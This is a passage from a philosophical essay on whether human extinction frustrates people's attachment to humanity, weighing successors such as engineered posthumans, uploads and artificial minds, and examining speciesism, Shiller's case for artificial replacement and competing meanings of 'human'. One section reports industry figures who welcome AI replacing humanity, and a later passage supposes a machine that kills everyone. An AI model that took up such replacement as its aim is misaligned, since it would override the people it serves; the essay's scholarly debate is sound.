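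By this standard, posthumans with better memories and longer lives might still continue our history, even if their parents chose these changes for them. The paper suggests that altering humanity so that every newborn is female, an example from Robert Sparrow, would be too fundamental a break. Mogensen describes a different standard, on which it doesn't matter how alien our descendants become as long as they change for the right reasons. A composer who held this view might accept singers she could barely recognise if their ancestors had changed themselves thoughtfully, but reject more familiar ones whom a tyrant had designed.

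What satisfies an attachment to humanity therefore depends on whether its object is a kind, a lineage or a shared history.

| Successor or case | Attachment to a kind | Attachment to a lineage | Attachment to a shared history |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evolved descendants | Not once they differ enough from us | Satisfied | Satisfied if some of our culture reaches them |
| Engineered posthumans | Not if the changes are large | Satisfied | Satisfied if the changes don't break with our past |
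| Uploaded minds | Perhaps in mind, but not in body | Not by birth | Probably satisfied |
| Artificial minds | Not satisfied | Not satisfied | Perhaps satisfied, if they carry on our culture |
| An unrelated species with our archive | Not satisfied | Not satisfied | Perhaps satisfied, if they make our culture part of their own |
| Humans grown from stored DNA | Satisfied | Not satisfied if the line must be unbroken | Satisfied if they recover enough of our culture |

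So the conclusion that extinction frustrates these interests "whatever follows it" does not hold for everyone who has them. If Bennett would be content with any descendants of ours, the disappearance of *Homo sapiens* need not disappoint him. Someone who loves the human tradition might get what she wanted from uploads, or even from artificial minds.

The conclusion is safest for people who want the kind, the lineage and the history together. They want there to be human beings in the year 3000 who descend from us in the ordinary way and have inherited some of what we made. None of the six cases gives them all of this for certain, and most of them clearly don't. Scheffler's remarks suggest that he wants all three, and Wallace's description of humanity makes the combination seem natural. But each added condition needs its own explanation, or the critic can again complain that the wording was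 chosen to exclude successors.

Some people may not know which of these things they want, and there may be no fact about which one they want. The composer has loved human beings all her life, but everyone she has met had ancestors and came from within human history. If asked whether she would mind a choir of people grown from DNA, she might think for a long time and truthfully say that she has no idea.

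## Whether an interest in one's own kind should count

Suppose the composer is sure she wants human singers in the year 3000. If successors replace us, she won't get them. It doesn't follow that anyone has a reason to prevent this, because other people may rightly ignore some interests. If a man is miserable because a black family has bought the house next door, the family need not weigh his misery against their wish to live there.

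### Wanting white people in the year 3000

The composer has a neighbour who wants there to be white people in the year 3000. He says that they are his own kind, that everyone who brought him up was white, and that he loves the songs they taught him. He doesn't claim that white people are cleverer or kinder than anyone else. Most people would find his wish ugly, and few would think they ought to help him. But the composer gives the same sort of reasons for wanting there to be human beings. She talks about love and a shared past, and doesn't think humans are better than posthumans.

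Philosophers call discriminating between individuals because of their species "speciesism". Some philosophers regard it as a prejudice like racism or sexism, as Caviola explains on an Oxford ethics blog. Derek Shiller applies the charge to extinction in *In Defense of Artificial Replacement* (2017). He grants that our attachment to our own species is understandable, but says that such attachments lead to familiar biases in favour of our own sex, subculture, race or species, and that we should do our best to set them aside.

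The philosopher Bernard Williams thought that critics of speciesism were making a mistake, and a University of Oregon page on his lecture *The Human Prejudice* quotes him as saying that they try to project human attitudes onto the universe. People once believed that human beings had an absolute importance because God had made the universe with us particularly in mind. Williams writes in the lecture that this idea "seems firmly dead or at least well on the way out". He doesn't think there is a cosmic scale on which we could score either high or low. On his view, then, the loss of that belief doesn't show that human beings matter very little, or that anyone who favours them is overrating them, because we can overrate something only if it has a correct rating.

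Christopher Grau defends Williams in *A Sensible Speciesism?* and quotes Williams's claim that our activities can have or lack significance only from our own point of view. Williams preferred to call this outlook "humanism" and denied that it was a prejudice. According to a summary in the blog post *Bernard Williams* (2013), he thought that we have to start from what we care about and then consider who might belong with "us".

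Finneron-Burns uses this idea to explain why it might matter that human beings, rather than machines, do the thinking and make the music. She says it wouldn't matter from the point of view of the cosmos who had these capacities, but it might matter to us because we feel kinship with our own kind. She concludes that it is no better for intelligent life to continue without humans than for humans to go extinct. This goes further than the distinction supports, because many people who feel kinship with humans also care about music and knowledge. Even judged by what matters to us, a planet of conscious nonhuman musicians would usually be better than a dead one.

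Critics of speciesism also probably don't need a cosmic point of view. The teaching notes *Bernard Williams, The “Human Prejudice” (“privilege”)* object that people can judge, from a human point of view, that humans are not more important than other creatures. This seems right. Someone who criticises the composer's neighbour doesn't claim to speak for the universe, and it would be no defence for the neighbour to reply that white people matter to him.

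Grau discusses several complaints of this kind by Julian Savulescu, a bioethicist who thinks Williams underestimates how similar speciesism and racism are. One is that Williams relies on a disputed view about reasons, roughly that people have a reason to do something only if it connects with what they already care about. On that view, a thorough racist might have good reasons to favour his race. Williams's best reply is probably to ask who belongs with "us". The racist neighbour shares a language, a street and most of his hopes and worries with the people he leaves out, so we can tell him he has drawn the line in the wrong place. But in 2600 someone might say the same to a human who left out artificial minds.

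### Where the comparison with race breaks down

Some wishes for a group to survive are unlike the neighbour's. A woman may belong to a people with only forty members left and want it to still exist in a hundred years. Hardly anyone would call her a racist, and some would try to help. So wanting one's own group to continue can't be wrong in itself.

The neighbour's wish is objectionable partly because such wishes usually rest on contempt or false beliefs, whatever he says about it. It is also objectionable because ensuring that there are white people in the year 3000 might require controlling whom people marry or where they live. The woman from the small people has no right to do this either. She may be sad if her daughter falls in love with an outsider, but she may not forbid the wedding.

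The composer can have her singers without making anyone suffer, at least for now. The complaint about speciesism began with animals, which already exist and have interests that people ignore. The artificial choir of the year 3000 does not exist yet, and if nobody ever makes it, it will have no complaint unless merely possible beings can have complaints. But if there are conscious artificial minds in 2400 and they need land and electricity to survive, people who kept everything for human beings would harm them much as racists harm their victims, and the composer's love of her own kind would not justify that harm.

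Species may seem to differ more deeply than races, because Black and white singers have the same kinds of bodies and childhoods, and artificial minds might have neither. That is a good reason to expect an artificial choir to be different, but the composer can't appeal to differences in how it would sing, because she still wanted human singers when she imagined successors who played the role perfectly. She has to rely on her history with human beings, and the neighbour would say that he has a history too. Her best reply is that his history never belonged only to white people, and that she doesn't ask anyone to suffer for hers.

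The comparison with race is closest when the change is gradual and voluntary. A race can disappear because its members marry other people and have children of mixed ancestry. Suppose parents freely choose small genetic changes for their children, and after ten generations their descendants are no longer human but still know the family's stories and songs. Someone who mourned merely because the descendants' genes had changed would sound rather like the neighbour. There is more to mourn if people instead stop having children and artificial minds take over, because human families then end.

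### Replacing a family with better people

In *Why I am not a successionist* (2025), Nina Panickssery compares our species to a family. She would not want her relatives killed or sterilised to make room for smarter, kinder and happier people. She agrees that a definition of moral value that required biological humans would be hard to justify, but says she doesn't need one, since she can prefer her family without believing that everyone else should prefer it too. In the discussion that followed, she added that people with different families can agree that each of them may prefer their own. She expects most people's preferences about the species to coincide anyway.

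This helps the composer, because most people think it decent to favour one's own family. But killing or sterilising people against their will wrongs them whether or not anyone prefers them to their replacements, so much of the horror in Panickssery's example may have nothing to do with kinship. Suppose instead that the family decides to have no more children, and that some delightful people move into the house after the last of them dies. A cousin abroad might be sorry that the family had ended, but few people would think anyone should have prevented it.

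Panickssery says that biology hardwired her preference. One reader replied that he also has a hardwired urge to hurt people who oppose him, and works hard to restrain it. Another answered that the urge to hurt people sabotages our other aims, whereas we can love our own kind without giving up anything else. The first reader disagreed, since someone who also wants there to be as much happiness as possible might have to choose between human beings and happy machines. He seems right about that, but a conflict with other aims is alone only a reason to weigh the preference against them, not to discard it.

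The same reader suggested that we might one day make beings we would love more than we love other humans. Perhaps we could, but a girl whose parents send her to live with strangers might also come to love the strangers, and that would not justify sending her away.

Partiality towards one's family also has limits. A father may spend his savings on his daughter's education even when a stranger's child needs the money more, but he may not steal the stranger's savings to pay for it. If the comparison with families holds, the composer's interest should count for something, but it can't give her a right to whatever would satisfy it.

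### Shiller's case for replacement

Shiller thinks that it would be good for humanity to make way for artificial creatures. His argument runs as follows.

1. We will be able to make artificial minds that resemble natural minds in every morally relevant way we choose.
2. It will be fairly easy to make them without the traits that spoil human lives.
3. If we can make life much better for later generations without giving up too much ourselves, we ought to do it, even if this changes who will exist.
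4. The resources that keep human beings alive would support better lives if we spent them on artificial creatures.
5. So, once we can make such creatures, we should bring about our own extinction and leave the resources to them.

Shiller mostly takes the first step for granted, including the claim that such minds could be conscious. To support the second step, he says evolution favoured traits that helped our ancestors survive, whether or not those traits made them happy. As a result, we age, want things we can't have and treat each other cruelly, and he sees no need to pass any of this on.

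Shiller calls the third step the Future Beneficence Principle. He starts his defense with a claim most people accept, that we should not benefit ourselves at a far greater cost to future generations. Suppose we go on burning coal, and this leads to terrible heat in 2200. If we had stopped, different couples would have met and different people would have been alive in 2200, so we have not made any particular person worse off. Burning the coal still seems wrong, and Shiller thinks this must be because we chose the future with less well-being. But then we should have a matching reason to choose a future with more. He adds that if we had special reasons to avoid harming the future and no reason to benefit it, we might have to reject nearly every large policy, because nearly all do some harm as well as good.

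A critic could accept the point about coal but reject the principle. Perhaps the amount people would suffer in the heat is a reason not to create them. That doesn't obviously give us a reason to replace people who would have good lives with others whose lives would be even better.

The fourth step is partly a claim about efficiency. Human beings need farmland and a lot of space, and Shiller thinks artificial creatures might not. He also thinks it will probably be easier to start from scratch than to improve human beings. If imperfections give our lives depth, he says, we can build the right ones into the new creatures, and he mentions gambling problems and neurotic insecurity in love.

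He concludes only that replacing ourselves with artificial offspring would be "the good and decent thing". He does not want anyone to impose replacement on people or to stop them from having children. Each generation could be smaller than the one before, and the last humans would have their artificial offspring for company. He accepts that sceptics may treat the argument as a reason to reject one of its assumptions.

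The composer could object that the loss to us is not small. Shiller considers the loneliness and despair that the last humans might feel, and thinks they need not feel either. He doesn't count the frustration of interests like hers as a further loss, although many living people may have them. He thinks nobody can give a weighty justification for wanting human beings always to be around. But people can be harmed by losing something they are attached to, even if they can't give much justification for the attachment. If the council knocks down an old man's bungalow to build a better one, he has lost something, even if he can't explain what was special about the bungalow. To leave out the composer's loss altogether, Shiller needs to show that her interest is a mere bias, so this part of his argument depends on the comparison with race.

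Giving the composer what she wants might also take few resources. In discussing diversity, Shiller says that we could keep a token number of humans in small communities. A village with a good choir might be enough for her, and it would use very little of the planet. But someone who loves humanity and hopes it will flourish might want much more than a village, just as someone who loves a forest would not be content with a few trees in a botanical garden.

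### Rueda on the interests of posthumanity

*Genetic enhancement, human extinction, and the best interests of posthumanity* (Rueda, 2022) examines a similar argument, which starts from Savulescu's view that parents who are going to have a child should choose, from the children they could have, the one who can expect the best life. Rueda extends this to the whole species. If humanity is going to have descendants anyway, perhaps it should aim for the ones who will have the best lives, and these may be posthumans. He calls this duty the Principle of the Best Interests of Posthumanity.

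He thinks this principle could lead to a duty to go extinct if we combine it with a strict concern for everyone's well-being, whatever their species. Suppose posthuman lives would contain twice as much well-being as human lives. A world of six billion posthumans would then contain more well-being than a world of ten billion humans. If only the amount of well-being matters, humans should let posthumans replace them.

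Rueda rejects the principle. He points out that many people would refuse to take part, so humans and posthumans would probably live side by side, perhaps violently or with great inequality. He also thinks it would be unfair to impose heavy burdens on people, and on animals in research laboratories, for the sake of posthumans who may never exist, since an asteroid could strike before the transition was complete. Finally, we don't know what posthumans would value. A chimpanzee could hardly plan a good life for a human being, and we may be no better at planning one for posthumans. They might even be dissatisfied with themselves and want to be replaced by another species.

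These are good reasons not to begin such a programme. But they depend on the transition being difficult and its results uncertain, and the composer would still object to a transition that was easy and sure to succeed. Rueda comes closest to her complaint when he mentions people who would refuse to take part. He treats their refusal mainly as a source of social harm, whereas she might say that it should count even if overcoming it did no such harm.

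### Who favours replacement now

Some people in the technology industry now hold views like Shiller's. In Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026), Sigal Samuel describes an invitation-only symposium about creating a "worthy successor" to humanity, which the AI market researcher Dan Faggella organised in New York in September 2025. According to Samuel, the guests included people from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI, and from think tanks that influence American policy. Landymore reports in *Top AI Industry Figures Secretly Hoping AI Will Wipe Out Humankind* that David A. Price, in the Wall Street Journal, calls people with this outlook "cheerful apocalyptics".

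Faggella compares consciousness to a flame and humanity to a torch that carries it. He thinks that if AI could carry the flame further and have far better experiences than ours, we should perhaps let it. This argument is close to Shiller's, and one can accept it while granting that people would lose something. Larry Page, a co-founder of Google, instead accused Elon Musk of "speciesism" in 2015 for opposing a takeover by digital minds. If that accusation is fair, Musk's wish for humans to stay in charge may deserve no weight.

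Guillaume Verdon, who founded effective accelerationism, a movement to develop advanced AI as fast as possible, speaks of faith in the universe's drive towards more intelligent systems. This seems to be the projection Williams complained about, since even if the universe tends to produce intelligence, it doesn't follow that we ought to help. An AI company researcher at the symposium told Samuel that he would not mind if humans died out, because AI systems have learned from human writing and so the human spirit would live on. That might satisfy someone who cares only about our culture, but it would do very little for the composer.

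Vox shows that such people exist and that some of them are influential, but not how many there are. Not everyone who attended the symposium agreed with it. One of the speakers, the former congressman Brad Carson, said that he wanted AI to remain a tool for human flourishing. Some of the guests were transhumanists, who hope to keep some version of humanity going. Faggella told Carson that this was "probably the only room in the country where most people disagree with you". Samuel rejects replacement because value is always value to someone and "we're valuable to us", a reason Williams might have given. But she doesn't think humanity should stay exactly as it is, because people have been changing themselves since they took up farming.

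### Humanity and the welfare of future lives

Humanity's survival can conflict with welfare even if there are no successors. Fanciullo uses such conflicts to argue against philosophers who, like Frick, think humanity has a value beyond the welfare of future people. Suppose people go on being born indefinitely, but every life is slightly worse than no life at all. Fanciullo thinks extinction would be better, and expects these philosophers to agree. If every life were instead slightly better than no life at all, survival would be better. If we start with these good lives and make them bad one at a time, at some point survival stops being better than extinction.

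If only welfare counts, humanity's survival stops being better than its extinction when the good and bad lives balance. Philosophers who give humanity extra value would presumably put that point later. If they put it where the bad lives outweigh the good by the smallest possible amount, humanity's extra value is no more than the difference between one slightly good life and one slightly bad one. If they put it much later, Fanciullo can't find a reason for choosing one point over another that isn't arbitrary.

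They might reply that survival and extinction are roughly equal in the middle, as Einstein and Bach might be roughly equal in genius. Fanciullo thinks this only moves the problem, because there would still have to be a first point at which survival was worse.

He says in a note that his arguments don't concern reasons based on attachment. But we could similarly ask the composer how many slightly bad lives would be acceptable for the sake of having her singers. She can't give an exact number, but this is normal when interests conflict. Nobody can say exactly how late a wedding party may go on when the neighbours want to sleep. It shouldn't go on until dawn every night for a week, but the couple's wish to celebrate still counts for something.

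The composer also doesn't have to worry if her interest turns out to be small. Philosophers who say that humanity has final value usually mean that it has a lot, so it would be embarrassing for them if that value could outweigh only one slightly bad life. The composer makes no such claim about her interest. She can admit that her wish for singers would not justify centuries of misery, and she probably wouldn't enjoy the thought of miserable people singing her songs.

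An interest in one's own kind conflicts with welfare more often if successors would replace us. Fanciullo compares survival with a world that has no people in it, so to get a conflict he has to imagine human lives that are bad on the whole. With successors, there is a conflict whenever they would live better than we do, even if human lives are very good.

### How much weight the interest has

Someone might accept that the composer's interest would be frustrated but still conclude that the interest counts for nothing. The comparison with race doesn't establish this, because wanting one's own group to survive can be harmless. Hedonists might still accept the conclusion, but they also have to accept that the friend who burned the composer's songs did nothing that was bad for her.

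It is more plausible that the interest counts but can be outweighed. How easily depends on whether we should count the good lives that successors would have. If merely possible beings have no claim to exist and we have no other reason to create them, little weighs against the composer's interest, so even a weak interest might prevail. If we should count those lives, they might outweigh the interests of everyone alive today, because there could be trillions of them.

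Peter Singer defended a "debit view" that might protect the composer here. It holds that creating a new preference is like taking on a debt, and satisfying the preference only pays it off. A trillion contented artificial minds would then add nothing that could make up for her loss. McMahan (2025), in *Are animals – and persons – morally "replaceable"?*, argues that the debit view is untenable, partly because nobody gets everything they want, so every new child would leave some debt unpaid. The composer's human singers would have unmet wishes too, so the view would also count against creating them.

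A stronger conclusion is that people have a claim not to be replaced without their consent. A developer may not demolish your house against your will merely because he would build a nicer one for somebody else. Similarly, it might be wrong to replace humanity without people's consent, even if the successors would be happier. Shiller says his argument does not justify forcing replacement on anyone, so he could accept at least part of this conclusion.

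People already have claims not to be killed or sterilised, and these rule out the most brutal kinds of replacement whether or not anyone cares about the human species. A claim based on the interest in one's own kind has to add something to these. It might apply to a company that harms nobody directly but builds machines that gradually take over the land and the work, until human beings can no longer afford to have children. People could then object that the company had ended something they cared about without asking them.

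Whose consent would be enough is hard to say. If everyone had to agree, one person could veto a change that all other human beings wanted. If a majority could decide, the rest would have a vote but no real claim. The composer will have been dead for centuries by the time anyone decides. Suppose that everybody alive in 2490 freely chooses to raise artificial children and have no human ones. It would be monstrous to make them bear human children for the sake of her songs. She could leave them the scores and a letter explaining why she hoped there would be people to sing them, but they would still be free to have no human children.

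## What "the kind of beings we are" can refer to

In the letter she leaves with her scores, the composer might ask the people of 2490 to make sure "beings of our kind" are still there to sing them. Those people are about to raise artificial children. One of them could say that the children will be beings of the composer's kind, because they will think and feel much as she did. A biologist could reply that the children won't even be animals. Both speakers might be right, because they may be using the phrase in different senses.

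This kind of ambiguity is different from vagueness. "Bald" is vague because some men are neither clearly bald nor clearly not bald. "Bat" is ambiguous because it can mean the animal or the piece of cricket equipment, though we never find anything halfway between the two. "Human" may be both vague and ambiguous. A theory of vagueness might help with borderline cases, but the biologist and her colleague can't use it to work out which meaning the composer had in mind.

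The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Human Nature* remarks that people often fail to notice that "human" has several meanings, although this can affect whether a claim about humans is true. At least six meanings matter for extinction:

- members of *Homo sapiens*
- descendants of the human beings now alive, whatever they come to be like
- beings with minds like ours, whatever their bodies are made of
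- Earth-originating intelligent life, which is how Bostrom defines humanity
- moral agents, meaning beings that can respond to moral reasons, as long as they are human or humans gave rise to them, which is roughly Ord's definition
- human bodies with reason, culture and flourishing, which is the definition that Finneron-Burns defends

Mogensen describes a future that shows the appeal of a definition in terms of minds. No human organisms are left, but billions of emulated minds run on computers. They derive from scans of people who lived long before, and each has a psychology and a virtual body much like ours. He asks whether these people aren't human in some meaningful sense, and he expects many of us to think this outcome very different in value from what we usually picture as extinction.

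Bostrom, whom Finneron-Burns quotes, doubts that the biological concept of a species picks out anything we have reason to value. He thinks that if our descendants changed so much that they could no longer have interbred with us, this need not be a catastrophe and might be very desirable. Read literally, his own definition of humanity has odd results. It would include octopuses that became intelligent ten million years after we died out, but not visitors from another planet who had learned all our songs.

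Ord says he talks about humans because they are the only beings we know of that respond to moral reasons. He wants "humanity" to include any new kinds of moral agents we give rise to. A broad definition may suit him and Bostrom well, since they are asking which futures we should protect from catastrophe, but neither was trying to say what a composer wants when she asks for human singers.

### Hull on what a species is

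Biologists and philosophers disagree about what a species is, even though the biological meaning may look like the clearest of the six. It is natural to think of *Homo sapiens* as the class of animals with a certain sort of body or certain genes, just as gold is the class of atoms with 79 protons, wherever they formed.

The philosopher of biology David Hull thought this was a mistake. In *A Matter of Individuality* (1978), he argued that species can play their role in evolution only if they are historical individuals, each with its own location in space and time. By "individual" he meant a single thing, not necessarily an organism (the traditional term is "particular", according to Evolving Thoughts' *what is an individual*). On this view, *Homo sapiens* is more like the Habsburg family than like gold. Being a Habsburg requires the right connection to earlier Habsburgs, so a stranger with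 the famous jaw is not one.

Hull's reason is that evolution works through an unbroken chain of reproduction, in which each organism comes from earlier ones. It follows that an animal exactly like us on a distant planet would not belong to our species and, Hull thought, that a species can never return once it has died out. The people grown from stored DNA in 2900 would therefore not be members of *Homo sapiens*, even if no doctor could tell them apart from us.

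Slater and Clatterbuck, in *A Pragmatic Approach to the Possibility of De-Extinction*, dispute the claim that extinct species can't return. They are mainly interested in whether biologists could bring back animals such as the woolly mammoth. They point out that single things can sometimes have gaps in their existence. A watchmaker may take a watch to pieces for repair and put it together again, and one could say that the watch did not exist in between. (One could also say that it existed in pieces all along.)

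They also think Hull's argument about reproduction assumes what it needs to prove. Species normally continue without gaps, but the question is whether artificial methods could produce new members after a gap. They borrow a comparison from Judith Crane. Cars can run on petrol, but it doesn't follow that every car has petrol in it. Similarly, even if species can evolve and evolving requires continuity, it doesn't follow that every species must be continuous at all times.

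Another objection to bringing back species is that a clone of a dead man would not be that man. Slater and Clatterbuck reply that the clone would presumably still be a human being, and that bringing back a species requires only new members. They conclude that whether a species can return depends on how we classify species, and that the best classification depends partly on our purposes.

This seems sensible, but it means the composer can't just ask a biologist whether the people grown from DNA are human in the sense she cares about. An ecologist who wants mammoths to restore the Siberian grasslands may not mind a gap of ten thousand years. The composer may not mind a gap either, if she only wants human voices in 3000. But if she wants each generation to have learned from the one before, she has a reason to classify the people grown from DNA as Hull would.

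If Hull is right, *Homo sapiens* is not a kind in the way that gold is. Someone who said she wanted members of our species to exist in the future but didn't care where they came from would be contradicting herself. She could still want there to be animals with bodies and minds like ours, but animals from a distant planet would satisfy that desire.

### Three ways for humanity to end without the species dying out

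Finneron-Burns starts with the dictionary definition of humanity as all living human beings. By that definition, humanity will go extinct when the last of us dies. She gives three cases to show that people usually mean something more by "humanity".

Finneron-Burns thinks that humanity has ended in each of three cases where *Homo sapiens* still exists. In Last Man Standing, a catastrophe leaves perhaps one man and one woman, who can find food and have children but can't rebuild the population. In the Stupid Virus, a worldwide infection takes away everyone's ability to reason. Human bodies survive, but nobody can make music, use complex language or discover anything. In Hell on Earth, everybody lives a wretched life, perhaps because of a ruined climate or a totalitarian world government.

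One could explain this by defining humanity as certain abilities and achievements, together with flourishing. But uploads or conscious machines could then count as humanity after every human being had died. Finneron-Burns suspects that many people would resist this conclusion, so she adds human bodies to the definition.

The Stupid Virus is probably her most persuasive case. Parfit described people who think that the sciences, the arts and progress towards a just world matter most. As Finneron-Burns points out, these people have no reason to prefer the virus to extinction. The composer might also feel that she had little reason to prefer it, since nobody would be able to learn her songs. Finneron-Burns says that humanity does not continue in this case, although humans do. She does not say that the victims have stopped being human, and nothing in the case requires us to say so.

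Last Man Standing is less convincing. Finneron-Burns notes that even Bostrom would call it an existential catastrophe if a small human population survived in misery. But Bostrom's definition of an existential risk, as Sauchelli quotes it in *Artificial Intelligence, Personal Ontology, and Existential Risks*, covers the permanent and drastic destruction of our potential as well as extinction, so he can call the outcome catastrophic without thinking that humanity has ended. Suppose the two survivors live in the year 3000 and sing one of the composer's songs. The composer wanted human beings to sing her songs then, so her interest is satisfied. If humanity in Finneron-Burns's sense has already ended, her interest required only that there be human beings.

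Hell on Earth is the hardest case to accept for the view that humanity requires flourishing. Suppose a world government makes everyone miserable from 2500 until 2530, when it falls and people begin to live well again. On this view, humanity would go extinct in 2500 and return in 2530, even though many of the same people would be alive on both dates. It seems more natural to say that humanity survived thirty terrible years.

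Finneron-Burns herself draws the distinction that explains this when she discusses Frick and asks whether flourishing is part of what humanity is or only part of what makes humanity valuable. Her cases fit the second possibility at least as well as the first. Someone could see no point in prolonging a humanity that will always be miserable and still regard it as humanity.

Another remark of hers fits the second possibility better. She worries that the sacrifices needed to prevent a climate catastrophe might keep humanity going but cause real suffering. Her definition implies that if the suffering were so bad that nobody flourished, the sacrifices would not have kept humanity going at all. Her worry makes more sense if humanity can survive without flourishing.

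Finneron-Burns includes bodies for a different reason, the kinship we feel with our own species. Sauchelli is unpersuaded because he thinks this kinship should guide practical choices, such as a choice between policies, only if there is a strong enough reason for it to matter. That is a fair demand when deciding what governments should do. It is less of a problem for a definition meant to capture what many people care about, because people can care about their kin without a further reason. But such a definition needs evidence of what people care about, and Finneron-Burns relies mostly on what she suspects they would say.

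### Starting from the reason for caring

Mogensen suggests that what we should mean by "human" here depends on why we care about human survival. Suppose a woman donates to a charity that campaigns to save humanity because she loves people much as they are and wants to keep what is valuable about them. She has a reason to count future beings as human only if their minds and bodies are similar to ours.

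The second woman wants good values to govern the future. She knows that some of our present values are probably badly mistaken, but she thinks people who start from them and improve them are more likely to do well than indifferent nature or an unknown species that takes over. She has little reason to care whether future people resemble us, provided that their values changed in ways we could endorse. If a just society of very strange posthumans exists in the year 3000, she will have what she wanted and the first woman won't, although they supported the same cause.

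They could easily have spent those forty years without noticing the difference. Mogensen observes that we are less likely to face hard cases if we ask about survival until a date in the near future. If a pandemic killed everyone next year, there would be no posthumans or emulated minds for the two women to disagree about. For a related reason, *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* leaves the status of emulations open. The answer probably makes little difference to most present-day work on preventing extinction, but it might be very important by the date the composer chose.

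Mogensen's approach helps because it replaces a dispute about what a word means with a question about what someone wants. It works less well for people who want humans to survive simply because they love human beings. If we ask such a person why she cares, her answer uses the word "human", which we were trying to define. She might instead point to the people she has loved, but they were all members of *Homo sapiens*, descendants of earlier humans, and moral agents from Earth with minds like hers, so her experience fits nearly all the meanings equally well.

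His approach also complicates the claim that most people want humanity to survive. If the meaning varies with people's reasons, that claim may describe many different wants, and a single future could satisfy some and frustrate others.

### Organisms or minds

One could instead try to settle the meaning by asking what sort of thing each of us is. Sauchelli compares two answers. According to animalism, each of us is a human organism. Some animalists think an organism has to be living, so you cease to exist when you die. Others think you could go on existing for a while as a corpse.

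According to the psychological approach, each of us is a mind or self. Suppose surgeons move your brain into another body, and the person who wakes up has your memories and character. Many people feel that this person would be you. If they are right, you are not the organism you left behind. Supporters of this approach disagree about which mental states matter, how many must continue and what has to connect them.

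Sauchelli assumes that "we", "us" and "humanity" all refer to the same beings. On that assumption, he thinks, writers on AI risk need a "we" that is broad enough to include some of our descendants but excludes dangerous AI. They generally don't want to say we have gone extinct if our descendants evolve into a new species that still speaks some of our languages and enjoys our books. But if "we" covered every intelligent being, a machine that killed everyone might be one of us, which is the objection Torres raised to Bostrom's definition.

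He considers a property, H, that belongs to members of *Homo sapiens* and to any other biological organisms suitably related to them. The relation could include ancestry, and also keeping abilities such as using language and passing on culture. H therefore includes the evolved descendants but excludes machines.

It also has a drawback. Suppose that the environment deteriorates and people can survive only by gradually replacing everything except their brains and nerves with artificial parts, perhaps planning to grow new bodies later. An animalist who used H to define us would have to say that this procedure had made us extinct, even if it succeeded. Sauchelli suspects that many people who worry about extinction would disagree, which suggests that they think of themselves as minds.

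The psychological approach has trouble excluding machines, however. If consciousness requires living tissue, ordinary computers can't be beings of our kind. But Sauchelli thinks even a superintelligent AI might be one of us if minds depend only on how a system works, not on what it is made of. He doubts that digital systems can have the sort of consciousness he thinks characterises us.

It is also odd to use danger to decide who is one of us, because Genghis Khan was one of us despite being extremely dangerous, and a harmless machine may not be. Ord's definition is a little better, because it would exclude a machine that pursued its goals but couldn't respond to moral reasons. But it would include a machine that fully understood why killing everyone was wrong and did it anyway, as some people have done things they understood to be wrong.

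A more serious problem is the assumption that "we" and "humanity" refer to the same beings. Sauchelli argues that transhumanists who expect to survive as uploads shouldn't define a risk to us as a risk to organisms with property H, because they think we could exist without it. This is right if the risk is that you and I cease to exist. But a mind might be able to stop being human and still exist, as a student can stop being a student without dying. Then everyone could survive by uploading while humanity came to an end, as in the "benign" extinction Erler described.

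So we could not learn what the composer wants from a theory of what each of us is. If we are essentially minds, then conscious beings from another galaxy are in one sense the same kind of thing as she is. She might know this and still want a human choir.

### Which successors count

The table applies the six meanings to the six cases. It assumes that the successors are conscious, and that the evolved descendants and engineered posthumans have become new species.

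| Successor | *Homo sapiens* | Descendants of present humans | Minds like ours | Earth-originating intelligent life | Moral agents we give rise to | Human bodies with reason, culture and flourishing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evolved descendants | No: a new species | Yes: by birth | Perhaps: their minds may have changed greatly | Yes, if they are still intelligent | Yes, if they can respond to moral reasons | No: their bodies belong to another species |
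| Engineered posthumans | No: a new species | Yes: by birth | Perhaps: it depends on the changes | Yes: they come from Earth | Yes, if they can respond to moral reasons | No: their bodies belong to another species |
| Uploaded minds | No: not organisms | No: copied, not born | Yes, if the copying succeeds | Yes: they come from Earth | Yes, if they keep our moral abilities | No: no human bodies |
| Artificial minds | No: not organisms | No: built, not born | Perhaps: it depends on their design | Yes: people on Earth made them | Yes, if they can respond to moral reasons | No: no human bodies |
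| An unrelated species with our archive | No: a different species | No: no human ancestors | Perhaps: they might think as we do | Only if they evolved on Earth | No: we did not give rise to them | No: no human bodies |
| Humans grown from stored DNA | Disputed: no on Hull's view | Disputed: human genes, but no human parents | Yes: they have human brains | Yes: they come from Earth | Yes: they are moral agents with a human origin | Yes, if they have a culture and live well |

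Only the people grown from DNA might count as *Homo sapiens*. If they do, the last human hasn't died, so they aren't successors. No successor therefore belongs to *Homo sapiens*, but nearly all count as Earth-originating intelligent life.

This creates a dilemma for the argument that no successor can satisfy an interest in there being humans. If "human" means a member of *Homo sapiens*, successors are not human, but few people may want the future to contain members of that particular species. Take the parents who choose small genetic changes for their children, and suppose that in 3000 a committee of biologists announces that the singers belong to a new species, because they could not have had children with anyone alive today. The singers still catch colds, and they learned the composer's songs from their grandmothers. Someone who wanted there to be members of *Homo sapiens* has lost what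 she wanted, but most people would probably find the announcement interesting and not think of it as a loss. The philosopher Hilary Greaves, whom Sauchelli quotes, likewise says that our successors evolving into a distinct species would not in itself be a cause for concern.

If "human" means a being with a mind like ours, or a moral agent that we gave rise to, many more people probably have the interest. Most of us would be sorry if nobody in the future could fall in love or feel ashamed of a lie. But uploads and artificial minds might do both, so some successors could satisfy this interest.

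The phrase can also have meanings between these. Many people might want us to have descendants who carry on our history, which is close to Wallace's idea of a species that we love for more than its biology. Artificial minds and the unrelated species would not satisfy that interest, because they have no human ancestors, but engineered posthumans might. With such a meaning, part of the argument still holds, but its conclusion no longer applies to every successor.

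The dilemma also doesn't refute anyone who thinks the matter over and still wants members of *Homo sapiens*. Her interest may be unusual, but the argument began by claiming only that some people have such interests. If the biologists' announcement upsets her, she still hasn't gotten what she wanted, despite the kind grandmothers and the colds.

### Changing the meaning halfway through

People can easily miss the dilemma if they use "human" in two senses in the same argument. For example:

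1. Nearly everyone wants there to be human beings in the future.
2. If artificial minds replace us, there will be no human beings in the future.
3. So replacement would frustrate what nearly everyone wants.

Someone who agrees with the first step is probably comparing a future with people in it to an empty planet. She may want there to be somebody who can think and love, without having considered whether that somebody must be a member of *Homo sapiens*. The second step is certain only if "human" has its narrow, biological meaning. So the conclusion doesn't follow, because "human" can mean something different in each step.

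We can check for this mistake by replacing the word with the same definition throughout. If we write "members of *Homo sapiens*", the second step is true, but it is doubtful that nearly everyone wants what the first step describes. If we write "beings with minds like ours", the first step is much more plausible, but the second is false if the artificial minds are enough like ours.

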